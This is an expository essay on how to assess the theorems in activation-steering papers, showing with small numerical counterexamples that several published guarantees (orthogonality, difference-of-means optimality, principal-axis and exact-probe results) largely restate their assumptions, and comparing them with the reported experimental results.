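# Judging theoretical guarantees in activation-steering papers: when a theorem only restates its assumptions

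## Activation steering and the linear picture behind its proofs

Activation steering changes what a language model does without retraining it or rewriting its prompt. While the model runs, an engineer alters some of the numbers it computes, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers to them, and the output changes in tone, topic or willingness to comply. Researchers have used it to adjust sentiment, toxicity, the refusal of harmful requests and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Many papers that propose a steering method also include proofs meant to show that the edit strengthens the intended behaviour or leaves other behaviour alone. Most of these proofs rely on the same geometric picture, in which concepts are directions in a space.

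### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector at a given layer and token position. In GPT-2-XL, which some early steering experiments used, each activation has 1,600 numbers.

The computation inside a layer is nonlinear, but its output is added to the activation rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and describes it as the sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far. The paper also points out that no axis of the stream is special, because rotating the stream along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it would leave the model's behavior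 unchanged. The individual numbers in an activation therefore need not mean anything, so researchers look for meaning in directions instead.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the activation into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

### The geometry in two dimensions

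The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. For an activation h = (5, 0) and a direction v = (0.6, 0.8), h·v = 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. Dividing by the lengths of the vectors, 5 and 1, gives 0.6, the cosine of the angle between h and v. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, −1 means they point in opposite directions, and 0 means they are orthogonal, or at right angles.

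The projection of h onto v is the part of h that lies along v, here 3v = (1.8, 2.4). Subtracting it from h leaves r = (3.2, −2.4), which is orthogonal to v because r·v = 1.92 − 1.92 = 0. The arithmetic is the same for real activations, which have thousands of dimensions.

### Three edits and where the vector comes from

The commonest edit is addition. With a steering vector v and a strength α, the new activation is

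h′ = h + αv.

In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues computed v from a single pair of prompts. They ran "Love" and "Hate" through the model, subtracted one activation from the other, and added a multiple of the difference to its activations while it processed a new prompt.

A second edit projects the direction out. For v of length 1,

h′ = h − (h·v)v,

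which sets the coordinate along v to zero. In the example above it turns h into r.

The third edit rotates the activation within a plane, a method that Vu and Nguyen (2025) proposed in *Angular Steering*. One picks a second direction w of length 1, orthogonal to v, and takes p = (h·v)v + (h·w)w, the part of h in the plane of v and w. The edit keeps the length of p, points it at a chosen angle θ from v, and leaves everything outside the plane alone. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) gives the formula as

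h′ = h − p + ‖p‖(cos θ v + sin θ w),

where ‖p‖ is the length of p. At 90 degrees nothing remains along v, as with projecting out, although the length of p ends up along w and does not vanish. Every activation finishes at the same angle in the plane, whatever angle it started from.

Most current work takes v from many examples. Let a₁, …, aₙ be activations on text that shows the behaviour and b₁, …, bₘ activations on text that does not. The difference of means is

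v = (a₁ + … + aₙ)/n − (b₁ + … + bₘ)/m.

*Contrastive activation addition* uses this difference with matched pairs, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes it as the many-pair version of Turner's recipe. Vu and Nguyen computed the difference from 416 harmful and 512 harmless instructions to get a direction for refusal. Averaging removes most quirks of single prompts but keeps any other systematic difference between the two sets. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues warn that steering vectors may carry such correlations and dataset artefacts along with the intended trait (*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, 2026).

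### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that a concept corresponds to one direction is an empirical conjecture older than today's language models. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that in the word vectors of a small neural network, "king" minus "queen" roughly equalled "man" minus "woman". The pattern was inconsistent from the start. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, scored 75% on one set of analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

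In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed what *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) calls the linear subspace hypothesis, which holds that all of a model's information about a concept sits in one linear subspace. The 2023 paper therefore splits the representation space into a concept subspace and everything orthogonal to it, as steering proofs do. In 2022, work by Elhage and others on superposition (the representation of more features than there are dimensions) popularised the linear representation hypothesis in its present form, which holds that a model encodes concepts as directions in activation space.

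Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Much of that growth comes from papers that take the hypothesis for granted. The largest category in their survey, by far, is work that assumes linearity to justify a linear tool, such as steering vectors.

The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" also covers several claims of different strength. The strong version covers all the features a model uses, while the weak version covers only some of them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that a layer represents features linearly from the claim that a linear readout can recover them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family". If a proof invokes the hypothesis without specifying a version, readers can't tell which claim it assumes.

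The most influential attempt at precision came from Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They found three meanings in circulation:

- the differences between paired words, such as "king" and "queen", all lie along a common direction;
- a linear probe (a linear classifier on the activations) can measure the concept;
- adding a vector changes the concept without changing other concepts.

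The last of these already includes the condition that other things stay unchanged. To define "other", Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not.

Park and colleagues wanted separable concepts to be orthogonal, but training does not determine which concepts are at right angles in the ordinary sense. The model's output probabilities depend only on dot products between the final activation and the vectors in the unembedding matrix. Applying an invertible matrix to the activations and the compensating matrix to the unembedding vectors leaves every probability the same but can change the angles between concepts.

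Their answer was to change the inner product, the rule that generalises the dot product and so decides what counts as a right angle. A *causal inner product* is, by definition, one under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal. With a further assumption about how concepts vary over random vocabulary words, they arrived at a usable version,

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ y,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. They tried it on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a 7-billion-parameter model. Most pairs came out nearly orthogonal. Related concepts, such as different verb endings, did not, and one concept (thing to part) did not appear to have a direction at all. The device is still in use: *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies it to the question of how far a model keeps languages separate.

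*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives some support for ordinary angles too. It argues that, in a simplified model of language, gradient descent (the standard training procedure) tends to make independent concepts almost orthogonal in the ordinary sense.

Steering papers often cite this work for claims it does not support. Park and colleagues proved their theorems for the activation just before the unembedding and wrote that they did not address intermediate layers, whereas Turner and colleagues report that steering works best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues also criticize citing last-layer results for earlier layers. Orthogonality under a causal inner product also differs from the ordinary orthogonality, h·v = 0, that the edits above use.

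### The decomposition argument

The proof that recurs in steering papers needs none of this history. Take any activation h and any nonzero vector v. Set

c = (h·v)/(v·v) and r = h − cv.

Then r·v = h·v − c(v·v) = 0, so h = cv + r with r orthogonal to v. Now add αv:

h + αv = (c + α)v + r.

Adding αv changes the coefficient of v from c to c + α and leaves r unchanged. In the example, adding 2v to (5, 0) gives (6.2, 1.6), which is 5v plus the same remainder (3.2, −2.4).

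Getting from "r is unchanged" to "other concepts are unchanged" takes one more premise. Suppose that a second concept has direction w and that the model's value for it is h·w. After the edit the value is

(h + αv)·w = h·w + α(v·w),

so it stays put exactly when v·w = 0. With w = (0.8, −0.6), orthogonal to v, the value is 4 before the edit and 4 after. With w = (1, 0), whose cosine with v is 0.6, it goes from 5 to 6.2. The premise that makes the extra term vanish is the orthogonality assumption: the directions of different concepts are at right angles, so that moving along one leaves the others' coordinates unchanged.

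Ogasawara and colleagues correctly prove that steering with several vectors at once changes only the part of the activation within the span of those vectors. They then argue that a few directions are a tiny share of a large space, so steering "should have limited effect on the other aspects of the representation". Vu and Nguyen similarly list stability among the advantages of rotation because the edit changes only two directions, which "minimizes interference with other features". Both inferences may be right, but the algebra behind them holds for any vector v, including a random one, and the number of dimensions changed does not show how much the rest of the model depends on them.

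### From an edited activation to a behaviour

When a paper claims that steering changes or preserves a behaviour, the effect has to travel along a chain:

1. the edited activation;
2. the later layers, which compute on it;
3. the output probabilities for the next token;
4. the generated text, in which each sampled token becomes input for the next;
5. the judged behaviour, a score that a person, a classifier or another model gives the text.

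The decomposition argument covers only the first link, and the next operation can undo the separation. Many current models divide the activation by its overall size before each layer's computation. In the example, the edit raises the length of h from 5 to about 6.4, so the length of the remainder r falls from 0.8 of the total to about 0.62, even though r itself is unchanged in the residual stream.

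In experiments, steering along a concept's vector does not always have the intended effect. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steered models along the vectors of 53 concepts and checked whether a numerical readout for each concept moved in the intended direction. On prompts unrelated to the concepts, it did so for 48 concepts in a 32-billion-parameter model but only 36 in a 7-billion-parameter one. Another test used a broader concept's vector to steer models on texts about a narrower concept. When 136 concepts were ranked by how much their readouts moved, the steered concept's median rank was only between 17th and 48th.

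Park and colleagues do prove a theorem about the third link. Adding the right vector to the final activation raises the probability of "queen" relative to "king" without changing that of "King" relative to "king". They can prove this because there are no layers between that activation and the probabilities. The theorem still concerns choices between particular words rather than a trait like sycophancy.

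Turner and colleagues measured several links separately. Their "weddings" vector mainly raised the probabilities of wedding-related tokens. At the best layer, over 90% of the steered completions contained wedding words, against about 2% without steering. When they asked GPT-3.5 to judge whether completions were about a target topic, steering helped on every topic they tried except art. In a separate experiment with the model OPT, a classifier's average toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but a measure of disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8, an increase that no one could have predicted from the edited activation.

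The gap is clearest in Ogasawara and colleagues' results, which include both an exact theorem and a behavioural measurement. Two of their traits, seeking power and coordinating with other AIs, had steering vectors with a cosine of 0.87. Their method gives each trait its own coordinate, and setting one provably leaves the other unchanged. The coordination score, which compares the logits of two answer choices, still changed as they varied the power setting. Its average standard deviation was 0.678, down from 1.244 under plain addition. The method usefully cut the interference roughly in half, but if the theorem's guarantee extended to the score, the standard deviation would have been zero.

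In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) are broadly enthusiastic about steering but accept that it does not by itself guarantee robustness or safety.

### What "trivial" means

The decomposition argument is trivial. From here on, a trivial result is one that is correct, but from which a reader who already accepts its premises learns nothing new. Strictly speaking, every theorem is contained in its premises, but some take real work to derive and surprise people who had accepted every assumption. A trivial theorem restates its assumptions after a line or two of algebra.

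The critique *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* uses "trivial" in a related sense, to describe an observation rather than a proof. It repeats the orthogonality experiments from a follow-up to Park and colleagues' paper that uses the same inner product, first with categories of random, unrelated words and then with an untrained unembedding matrix. The near-right angles still appear. The critique calls the orthogonality a trivial consequence of the inner product and the high dimension, because a pattern that also appears in an untrained matrix is poor evidence about what training produced. The decomposition argument has the same weakness, since every line of its proof still holds when random numbers replace the model's weights and v.

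## Finding the assumption that does the work in a steering theorem

The decomposition argument is easy to recognise as trivial because its proof takes two lines. Some other steering theorems are just as trivial, but this is harder to see because they come with a page of definitions, a named inequality and an appendix. A reader can test a theorem by finding the premise without which the conclusion fails and checking how close that premise is to the conclusion.

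### The procedure

1. Write the claim in symbols. If an abstract promises an "optimal" vector, write down the quantity it optimises and the vectors it competes against. If the promise is that other concepts stay put, write down which concepts, and for which activations and strengths. Many claims shrink at this step.
2. List every premise, including the ones without the label "assumption". Definitions are a common hiding place, because a paper can define "effective" to mean "close in activation space". The choice of an objective is a premise too, since a proof that v minimises L matters only if L is worth minimising.
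3. Delete the premises one at a time and check whether the conclusion still follows. Some deletions are mechanical: replace the trained weights with random numbers, shuffle the labels, or swap in another dataset. If the conclusion survives, the premise did no work, however prominent it is in the text.
4. Look for the model's output in the conclusion. If only activations and directions appear there, the theorem stops at the first link of the chain from edited activation to judged behaviour.
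5. Build the smallest counterexample to the claim as the abstract puts it. Two dimensions are usually enough. A good counterexample also shows how far the conclusion goes wrong when the premise is only slightly off.

In step 3, you find that the claim that steering leaves other concepts unchanged depends on the orthogonality assumption. The earlier example with a cosine of 0.6 is a counterexample to the claim when that assumption is dropped.

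### Five kinds of result

An *algebraic identity* holds for every choice of vectors. The decomposition argument rests on one.

A property is *true by construction* when the method's definition guarantees it, whatever the model does. For example, projecting v out of an activation leaves no component along v because the edit subtracts exactly that component. Many guarantees about unchanged behaviour are true in this way. They can be useful to an engineer as descriptions of what the code does, but no experiment on a model could contradict them.

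A theorem that only finds the *optimum of an objective chosen to have that optimum* can still use respectable mathematics. *CANS* (2026), which scales neurons up or down, proves that its edit is the unique best one. The edit δ maximises g·δ, a linear estimate of the steering benefit, among all edits whose penalty ½δᵀFδ stays within a fixed limit. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the solution is a multiple of F⁻¹g. This derivation works for any nonzero vector g and any positive-definite matrix F, so anything specific to language models must come from the choice of g and F.

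*FishBack* (2026) solves nearly the same problem the other way round. It fixes the change in the target concept, q·δ, and minimises ½δᵀGδ, where the matrix G measures how far the edit δ moves the model's predictions. When G is invertible, the solution is a multiple of G⁻¹q, and when G is the identity matrix, it reduces to ordinary additive steering. The optimisation is again routine, but this objective refers to the model's output. A separate theorem in the paper supplies that connection, and a reviewer should focus mainly on that theorem.

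Sometimes a premise already contains the conclusion. The standard example is using the orthogonality assumption to prove that steering does not affect other concepts. The overlap is harder to see when the premise is stated in statistical terms and the conclusion in terms of steering.

A *conditional result with content* has premises that someone could check separately and a conclusion, often a number or a bound, that a reader who accepts the premises would not have predicted. The theory appendix of *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark for fine-grained control of language models, is meant to provide results of this kind. Its results are local, and each approximation comes with an explicit error term or assumption. One result bounds how much the linear approximation worsens as the steering dose grows. The appendix does not assume that every behaviour is linear or that one vector is best everywhere.

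These labels apply to single propositions. One paper can easily contain several kinds, as *Genesis Steering* does below.

### The difference of means as an optimum

Which steering vector should one use, and why? Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, answer with a theorem and an experiment. Their data are contrastive pairs. Each prompt has one response that shows the behaviour, with activation h₊, and one that does not, with activation h₋. Theorem 3.1 states that the vector minimising

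L(v) = E‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖²

is the difference of means. L is the expected squared distance between a steered negative activation and its positive partner. Im and Li infer that the difference of means "serves as the optimal steering vector".

For the proof, write d = h₊ − h₋ and m = E[d]. Then

E‖d − v‖² = E‖d − m‖² + ‖m − v‖²,

because the cross term 2(E[d] − m)·(m − v) is zero. Only the last term depends on v, and it vanishes exactly when v = m.

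This is a standard property of the mean. The mean of 0, 0 and 3 is 1, which is the number with the smallest total squared distance to the three. The median, 0, has the smallest total unsquared distance. If the three numbers were the differences between three pairs of activations along one axis, minimising squared distance would give a steering vector of length 1, while minimising unsquared distance would give no steering at all. Choosing between the two distances is a modelling decision, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

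The theorem has almost no other assumptions to delete. It allows any distribution of pairs with finite means, provided the differences also have a finite second moment. Without one, L is infinite for every v, but a finite dataset always has one. The pairing doesn't affect the result, because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means however positives are matched to negatives. The result holds even for an untrained network and for labels assigned by coin toss. It does depend on the choice of L, which includes neither the model's output nor any behaviour, so the theorem shows only that the mean difference is optimal for an objective chosen to make it optimal.

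The objective also sits awkwardly with the way people steer. Multiplying the optimal vector by a strength c gives

L(cm) = L(m) + (c − 1)²‖m‖².

At c = 2 the loss L is the same as without steering (c = 0), and at c = 3 it is higher. In their multiple-choice experiments, Im and Li used a validation set to choose the strength from six values between 0.5 and 3. That is a sensible way to get the desired behaviour, but someone who trusted L to measure good steering would not have tried 2 or 3.

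The experiments compare four vectors on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model:

- the difference of means;
- the first principal component (the direction of greatest variance) of the differences between paired activations;
- the first principal component of the activations themselves;
- the weights of a classifier that separates positive activations from negative ones.

The experiments cover seven behaviours, including corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and one-boxing (a choice in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a reliable predictor). For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability, in percent, of the answer that shows the behaviour. For open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated how well each response matched the behaviour, and the score is the difference in rating between steering towards the behaviour and steering away from it. Im and Li separately measured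 how steering changed the probability of the desired answer on multiple-choice questions where the unsteered model already favoured it.

| Behaviour | Multiple choice: difference of means / best other method | Open-ended: difference of means / classifier | Already favoured: difference of means / classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 68.9 / 46.9 | 0.22 / −0.10 | −9.1 / +8.8 |
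| Corrigibility | 85.7 / 79.5 | 2.28 / 7.58 | −44.4 / +10.7 |
| One-boxing | 65.1 / 54.0 | 2.66 / 0.09 | −6.6 / +12.4 |
| Refusal | 87.5 / 79.2 | 0.40 / 0.00 | −33.5 / +2.6 |
| Self-awareness | 64.9 / 40.3 | 0.76 / 0.00 | −20.8 / +1.4 |
| Survival instinct | 61.7 / 54.8 | 0.89 / 1.46 | −53.3 / +7.4 |
| Wealth seeking | 63.8 / 55.8 | 0.44 / 2.52 | −24.0 / +9.8 |

On multiple choice, the difference of means performs better in all seven comparisons, by 6 to 25 points, and does so again when Im and Li steer in the opposite direction. This is decent evidence for using it on that model and format. In open-ended text, it performs better on four behaviours and the classifier on three, including corrigibility, where the classifier's effect is more than three times as large. On questions where the model already favoured the desired answer, the difference of means lowers that answer's probability for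 every behaviour, while the classifier raises it.

Theorem 3.1 is equally true for the three behaviours where the classifier won and the four where it lost, so it cannot explain the ranking in either case, though Im and Li write that the multiple-choice results match it well. To predict behaviour from L, one must also assume that a vector with a lower L steers better, and the open-ended results count against that assumption about as often as they support it. The experiments are informative, but a reader would learn the same from them without the theorem.

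Unlike Theorem 3.1, the objective L and Im and Li's informal geometry can be used to predict when a method will fail. L averages over negative examples only, so it does not penalise damage to examples that were already positive, and Im and Li give this as the reason for the harm in the last column. Geometrically, a principal component follows the greatest variance, which need not be the direction that separates the behaviours. In the ideal case where every pair differs by the same vector, the differences have no variance, so their first principal component does not exist. The classifier's first training step from zero, by contrast, points exactly along the difference of means. In a plot of the corrigibility activations, the classifier's final vector had a similar direction to the difference of means but a much smaller scale.

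The ranking of methods changes with the task. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests steering on image representations, found that two methods that use principal components, LAT and PCA, led on its two simpler tests, one with watermarked images and one with corrupted images. The difference of means did worse on these tests. *SwordBench* attributes this to the fact that this method, like other popular ones, optimises something other than the steering metric.

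In *Who Moved My Z Boson?*, Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues (2026) steered a network that generates particle collisions, aiming to change the mass of the Z boson without disturbing the rest of the spectrum. Averaging the responses in their objective would have let upward and downward shifts in the other particles cancel, so they used squared responses, which gave a different optimal vector. It moved the Z mass between about 80 and 105 GeV and left most of the spectrum alone, although it also broadened the Z peak. This vector is also the optimum of a chosen objective, but the objective consists of derivatives of the measured mass, so a low score would have had a physical meaning.

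### A boundary on a principal axis

*Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) proposes computing the difference of means from the model's own fine-tuning data and supports the proposal with a proposition about the best direction. It defines one direction as more effective than another if an activation travels a shorter straight-line distance along it before crossing the boundary between the positive and negative regions, which limits the result to activation space.

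Proposition 1 has two assumptions:

- *Elliptical density.* The activations of both classes together form one cloud, and the density at h depends only on (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ), where μ is the centre and Σ a positive-definite matrix. Points of equal density lie on ellipsoids whose principal axes are the eigenvectors of Σ.
- *Principal-axis separability.* A flat boundary separates the two classes perfectly, and the unit vector u perpendicular to it is one of those eigenvectors.

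The conclusion is that the difference of the class means equals βu for some β > 0.

The proof uses reflection symmetry, with each activation written in coordinates along the principal axes, measured from μ. Flipping the sign of any coordinate other than the one along u leaves the density unchanged, because the density depends only on the squares of the coordinates, and leaves the class unchanged, because the class depends only on the coordinate along u. Every activation therefore has an equally likely mirror image in the same class, so within each class all the coordinates except the one along u average to zero. Both class means then lie on the line through μ in the direction u, and the difference between them is parallel to u. For an activation at distance D from the boundary, reaching the boundary along a unit vector q takes a step of length D/|u·q|, which is shortest when q is u or −u.

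If we drop the principal-axis assumption and keep the other premises, a 1991 theorem of Li, summarised in *A convex formulation for high-dimensional sparse sliced inverse regression* (2018), still gives the direction of the difference of means. When the data are elliptical and the class depends only on u·h, the class means lie along Σu from the centre, so their difference also points along Σu. This is parallel to u exactly when Σu is a multiple of u, which makes u an eigenvector of Σ, or in other words a principal axis. Given the other premises, then, the principal-axis assumption is equivalent to the conclusion of Proposition 1.

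The smallest counterexample has two dimensions. Take

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

and a boundary through the centre whose normal (the direction perpendicular to it) is along (1, −0.8). Then Σ(1, −0.8) = (0.36, 0), so the difference of means points along (1, 0). The angle between the two directions is about 39 degrees, and the path to the boundary along the difference of means is √1.64 ≈ 1.28 times the shortest one. The density is still elliptical and the boundary still separates the classes perfectly.

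The same numbers apply to a more familiar case, in which the two classes are overlapping Gaussian clouds, each with covariance Σ, and their means differ by (1, 0). The best linear boundary has normal Σ⁻¹(1, 0), which again points along (1, −0.8), 39 degrees from the difference of means.

The example also shows that a slight violation of the assumption can have a large effect. The principal axes of Σ are (1, 1), with variance 1.8, and (1, −1), with variance 0.2. The normal (1, −0.8) is only about 6 degrees from the short axis, but multiplying by Σ stretches the long axis nine times as much as the short one, which increases the misalignment to 45 degrees. Near the long axis, the same misalignment would shrink to less than one degree. A slight violation therefore does the most damage when u is close to a direction with a small eigenvalue. Bodin and colleagues call their assumption mild because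 it allows such directions and doesn't require u to be a dominant one.

The assumption of an elliptical cloud is less worrying. Li's theorem needs only a weaker condition, that the average activation for a given value of u·h changes linearly with that value. According to *The linearity condition and adaptive estimation in single-index regressions* (2010), elliptical data satisfy this condition exactly, and earlier work argued that high-dimensional data satisfy it approximately, since most low-dimensional projections of a large data cloud look close to normal. A direction that separates two behaviours is hardly a random projection, so it may be an exception, but the premise still has independent support, which the principal-axis premise lacks.

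The proof of Proposition 1 works unchanged for any dataset that satisfies the two assumptions. The proposition therefore gives no reason to prefer the model's fine-tuning data, although using that data is the paper's central proposal. The boundary in the proposition separates labelled examples, and the proof does not establish whether the model's behaviour changes when an activation crosses it.

Proposition 2 in the same paper is more informative. It concerns the case in which the fine-tuning data are not public, and the user has to pick out likely training examples from some other pool. Let π be the share of the pool that the model really trained on. Let t be the share of those examples that the filter keeps, and f the share of the others that it keeps by mistake. Suppose the mean activation of the others is off by a vector b. Without the filter, the estimate of a class mean is off by (1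 − π)b. With it, the error is

(1 − π)f / (πt + (1 − π)f) · b.

For π = 0.5, t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the error falls from 0.5b to about 0.11b, or 22.2% of its original value. This conditional result is modest, but it does more than restate its assumptions. The proof is Bayes' rule and some arithmetic, yet few readers could give the 22.2% figure from the premises alone. The formula also uses rates that one can estimate, and it shows that filtering makes the estimate worse if f exceeds t.

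Bodin and colleagues assume that the error in the other examples is independent noise, but the proof uses only the mean of that noise, so it doesn't need independence. It relies instead on the premise that filtering does not shift the mean activation within either group. They tested this premise on real activations and found that it fails, with the two classes shifting by different amounts.

Filtering the two classes unequally can bias the steering vector, because the vector is the difference between the class means. Suppose π = 0.5 and the same error b affects both classes. Before filtering, both means are off by 0.5b and the errors cancel, so the vector is unbiased. If the filter has t = 0.8 in both classes, but f = 0.1 in one and f = 0.4 in the other, the errors fall to 0.11b and 0.33b. Both means are more accurate, but the steering vector is now off by 0.22b. Bodin and colleagues restrict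 their claim about the vector to classes with equal rates, and they add that a smaller bias does not by itself guarantee better steering.

### An exact probe and a monotone response

Unlike the previous two theorems, Theorem 5.3 of *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) has a conclusion about what the model does. A vision-language-action model controls a robot. It takes camera images and an instruction, forms an internal representation λ, and produces a short sequence of actions u. Let y(u) be a physical quantity, such as the height of a mug, after the robot has carried out u. The theorem's conclusion is that moving λ further along a certain direction never lowers the expected value of y.

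The statement of the theorem contains one premise, an exact linear probe. There is a vector w, computed from the current representation, such that

y(u) = w·S(u) for every action sequence u,

where S(u) is a long list of features of the sequence called its signature. A second premise is in the definitions that precede the theorem. They model the policy, meaning the probabilities with which the robot chooses its actions, as

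p(u) ∝ μ(u) exp(λ·S(u)),

with μ a fixed baseline. The representation that the probe reads is thus also, by definition, the parameter that sets the action probabilities, and it acts through the same features S(u). Jeong and colleagues describe this as an "architecture-agnostic statistical abstraction" and do not present it as a fact about any particular robot model.

Put the two premises side by side. Changing λ to λ + αw multiplies each probability by exp(αw·S(u)), which the probe premise turns into exp(αy(u)). The steered policy is

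p_α(u) ∝ p₀(u) exp(αy(u)).

Steering, in other words, reweights the actions in favour of those with a high outcome, and the average outcome can hardly fall. With two equally likely sequences whose outcomes are 0 and 1, α = 2 raises the probability of the better one from 0.5 to 0.88. The proof makes this precise by differentiating the expected outcome with respect to α, which gives

E[y²] − E[y]² = Var(y) ≥ 0.

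The two premises together therefore largely contain the monotonicity result. The slope formula adds a prediction of how fast the outcome will respond, based on a variance that one can measure before steering. It also predicts that the response will level off once the policy has settled on a few extreme actions.

Jeong and colleagues treat an exact probe as an idealised limit and call the case of finite error "a separate robustness question that we leave for future work". They do prove, in Theorem 4.2, that for a suitable class of systems some representation makes the probe error arbitrarily small. But a trained model may not have that representation, and a small error does not by itself preserve the conclusion. Suppose the probe predicts outcomes of 0 and 0.1 for two action sequences and the true outcomes are 0.1 and 0. Both errors are 0.1, and steering towards the higher prediction lowers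 the true outcome at every strength. The same happens if all four values are divided by a thousand, which reduces the errors to 0.0001.

The theorem can be partly repaired while keeping the assumed form of the policy. When the steering direction comes from an imperfect prediction ŷ, the slope is the covariance of y and ŷ, which equals Var(ŷ) plus the covariance between the error and ŷ. The slope stays positive as long as the error has a smaller standard deviation than the prediction over the actions that the steered policy currently takes. Strong steering narrows that range of actions and reduces the spread of ŷ, so an error of fixed size is more likely to violate this condition as α grows. If the theorem included the condition, users could measure whether it holds.

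Jeong and colleagues first checked the theorem in a simulation with 671 candidate action sequences and a policy built to satisfy both premises exactly. The expected sideways position rose from 0 at α = 0 to 0.134 at α = 4 and 0.255 at α = 8, and eventually levelled off at 0.688. The slope matched the variance to about eleven decimal places. This confirms the algebra and the code, since only a mistake in one of them could have produced a different result.

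They then turned to OpenVLA-OFT, a pretrained robot model where neither premise holds by design. The theorem's direction has the wrong coordinates for this model, so it cannot simply be added to the representation. They instead used the gradient of the probe's prediction, computed through the part of the model that turns representations into actions. Steering along this gradient raised the chosen quantity steadily in 138 of 140 test cases. By definition, small enough steps along a gradient increase the predicted quantity. This result goes further because the simulated physical quantity also rose, and did so over the whole range of strengths they tried.

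The plain probe direction, which ignores how the model converts representations into actions, did much worse, with at most three quarters of the effect of the best available direction. For the height of the robot's gripper, its effect was 0.4 millimetres, compared with 9.5 for the best direction. Jeong and colleagues conclude that being able to read a quantity from a representation is different from being able to control it. In the theorem, the two coincide because of how the policy is defined.

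## Guarantees that steering leaves other behaviour unchanged

The most common guarantee in steering papers is that an edit changes the intended behaviour and leaves the rest unchanged. The proofs usually show that something stays exactly fixed, such as a coordinate, a set of sample activations or most of the dimensions of the space. How useful the guarantee is depends on how much of the model's other behaviour stays fixed as a result.

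### Separate coordinates for similar traits

Ogasawara and colleagues deal with traits whose steering vectors point in similar directions, so that pushing an activation along one also moves it along the other. Their remedy is a change of coordinates. Put the k steering vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix U. Let Q be a matrix whose columns have length 1, are mutually orthogonal and span the same subspace, and let V = QᵀU, so that U = QV. The trait coordinates of an activation x are

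f_U(x) = V⁻¹Qᵀx,

and the part of x outside the subspace is r = x − QQᵀx. To steer, one computes z = f_U(x), changes the chosen entries to get a new list z′, and rebuilds the activation as

x′ = r + QVz′ = r + Uz′.

In other words, z holds the coefficients in x = r + z₁u₁ + … + z_k u_k. The theorem gives this map four properties:

1. Each steering vector gets its own coordinate. f_U(u_j) is the list e_j, with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere.
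2. The map loses nothing, because x = r + QVf_U(x).
3. Steering two traits gives the same activation in either order.
4. The map is linear, so it sends the mean of a set of activations to the mean of their coordinates.

Each proof takes about a line. The first holds because V⁻¹Qᵀu_j = V⁻¹QᵀQVe_j = e_j. The second holds because QVV⁻¹Qᵀx = QQᵀx, and adding r gives x. The third holds because overwriting two different entries of a list gives the same list in either order, and the fourth because f_U is multiplication by a matrix. The proofs assume only that V has an inverse, which is true exactly when the steering vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). A handful of random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always linearly independent.

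The theorem guarantees that steering one trait leaves the second trait's coordinate unchanged, but the dot product with the second trait's vector can still change. Let u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.8, 0.6), whose cosine is 0.8, and let x = (2.6, 1.2) = u₁ + 2u₂. Raising the first coordinate from 1 to 3 gives (4.6, 1.2). The second coordinate is still 2, but the dot product with u₂ rises from 2.8 to 4.4. Steering along u₁ cannot affect the second coordinate because that coordinate measures x along the protected direction (0, 1), which is at right angles to u₁. The second trait is therefore unaffected if later layers read it along (0, 1), but not if they read it along u₂. For the power-seeking and coordination vectors, whose cosine is 0.87, the protected direction has a cosine of only about 0.49 with the coordination vector.

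The paper's main example concerns a chatbot for psychotherapy, which should be warm but not sycophantic. Ogasawara and colleagues tried to lower sycophancy and raise warmth at once, and they report these scores in percent:

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy only | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth only | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, plain addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
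| Both, separate coordinates, additive | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, separate coordinates, set to a target | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Plain joint steering lowers warmth by 31.5 points, and the last two methods recover 12 to 13 of them. The model still ends up far less warm than it was without steering, although the edit was meant to increase warmth, so separating the coordinates exactly does not separate the behaviours.

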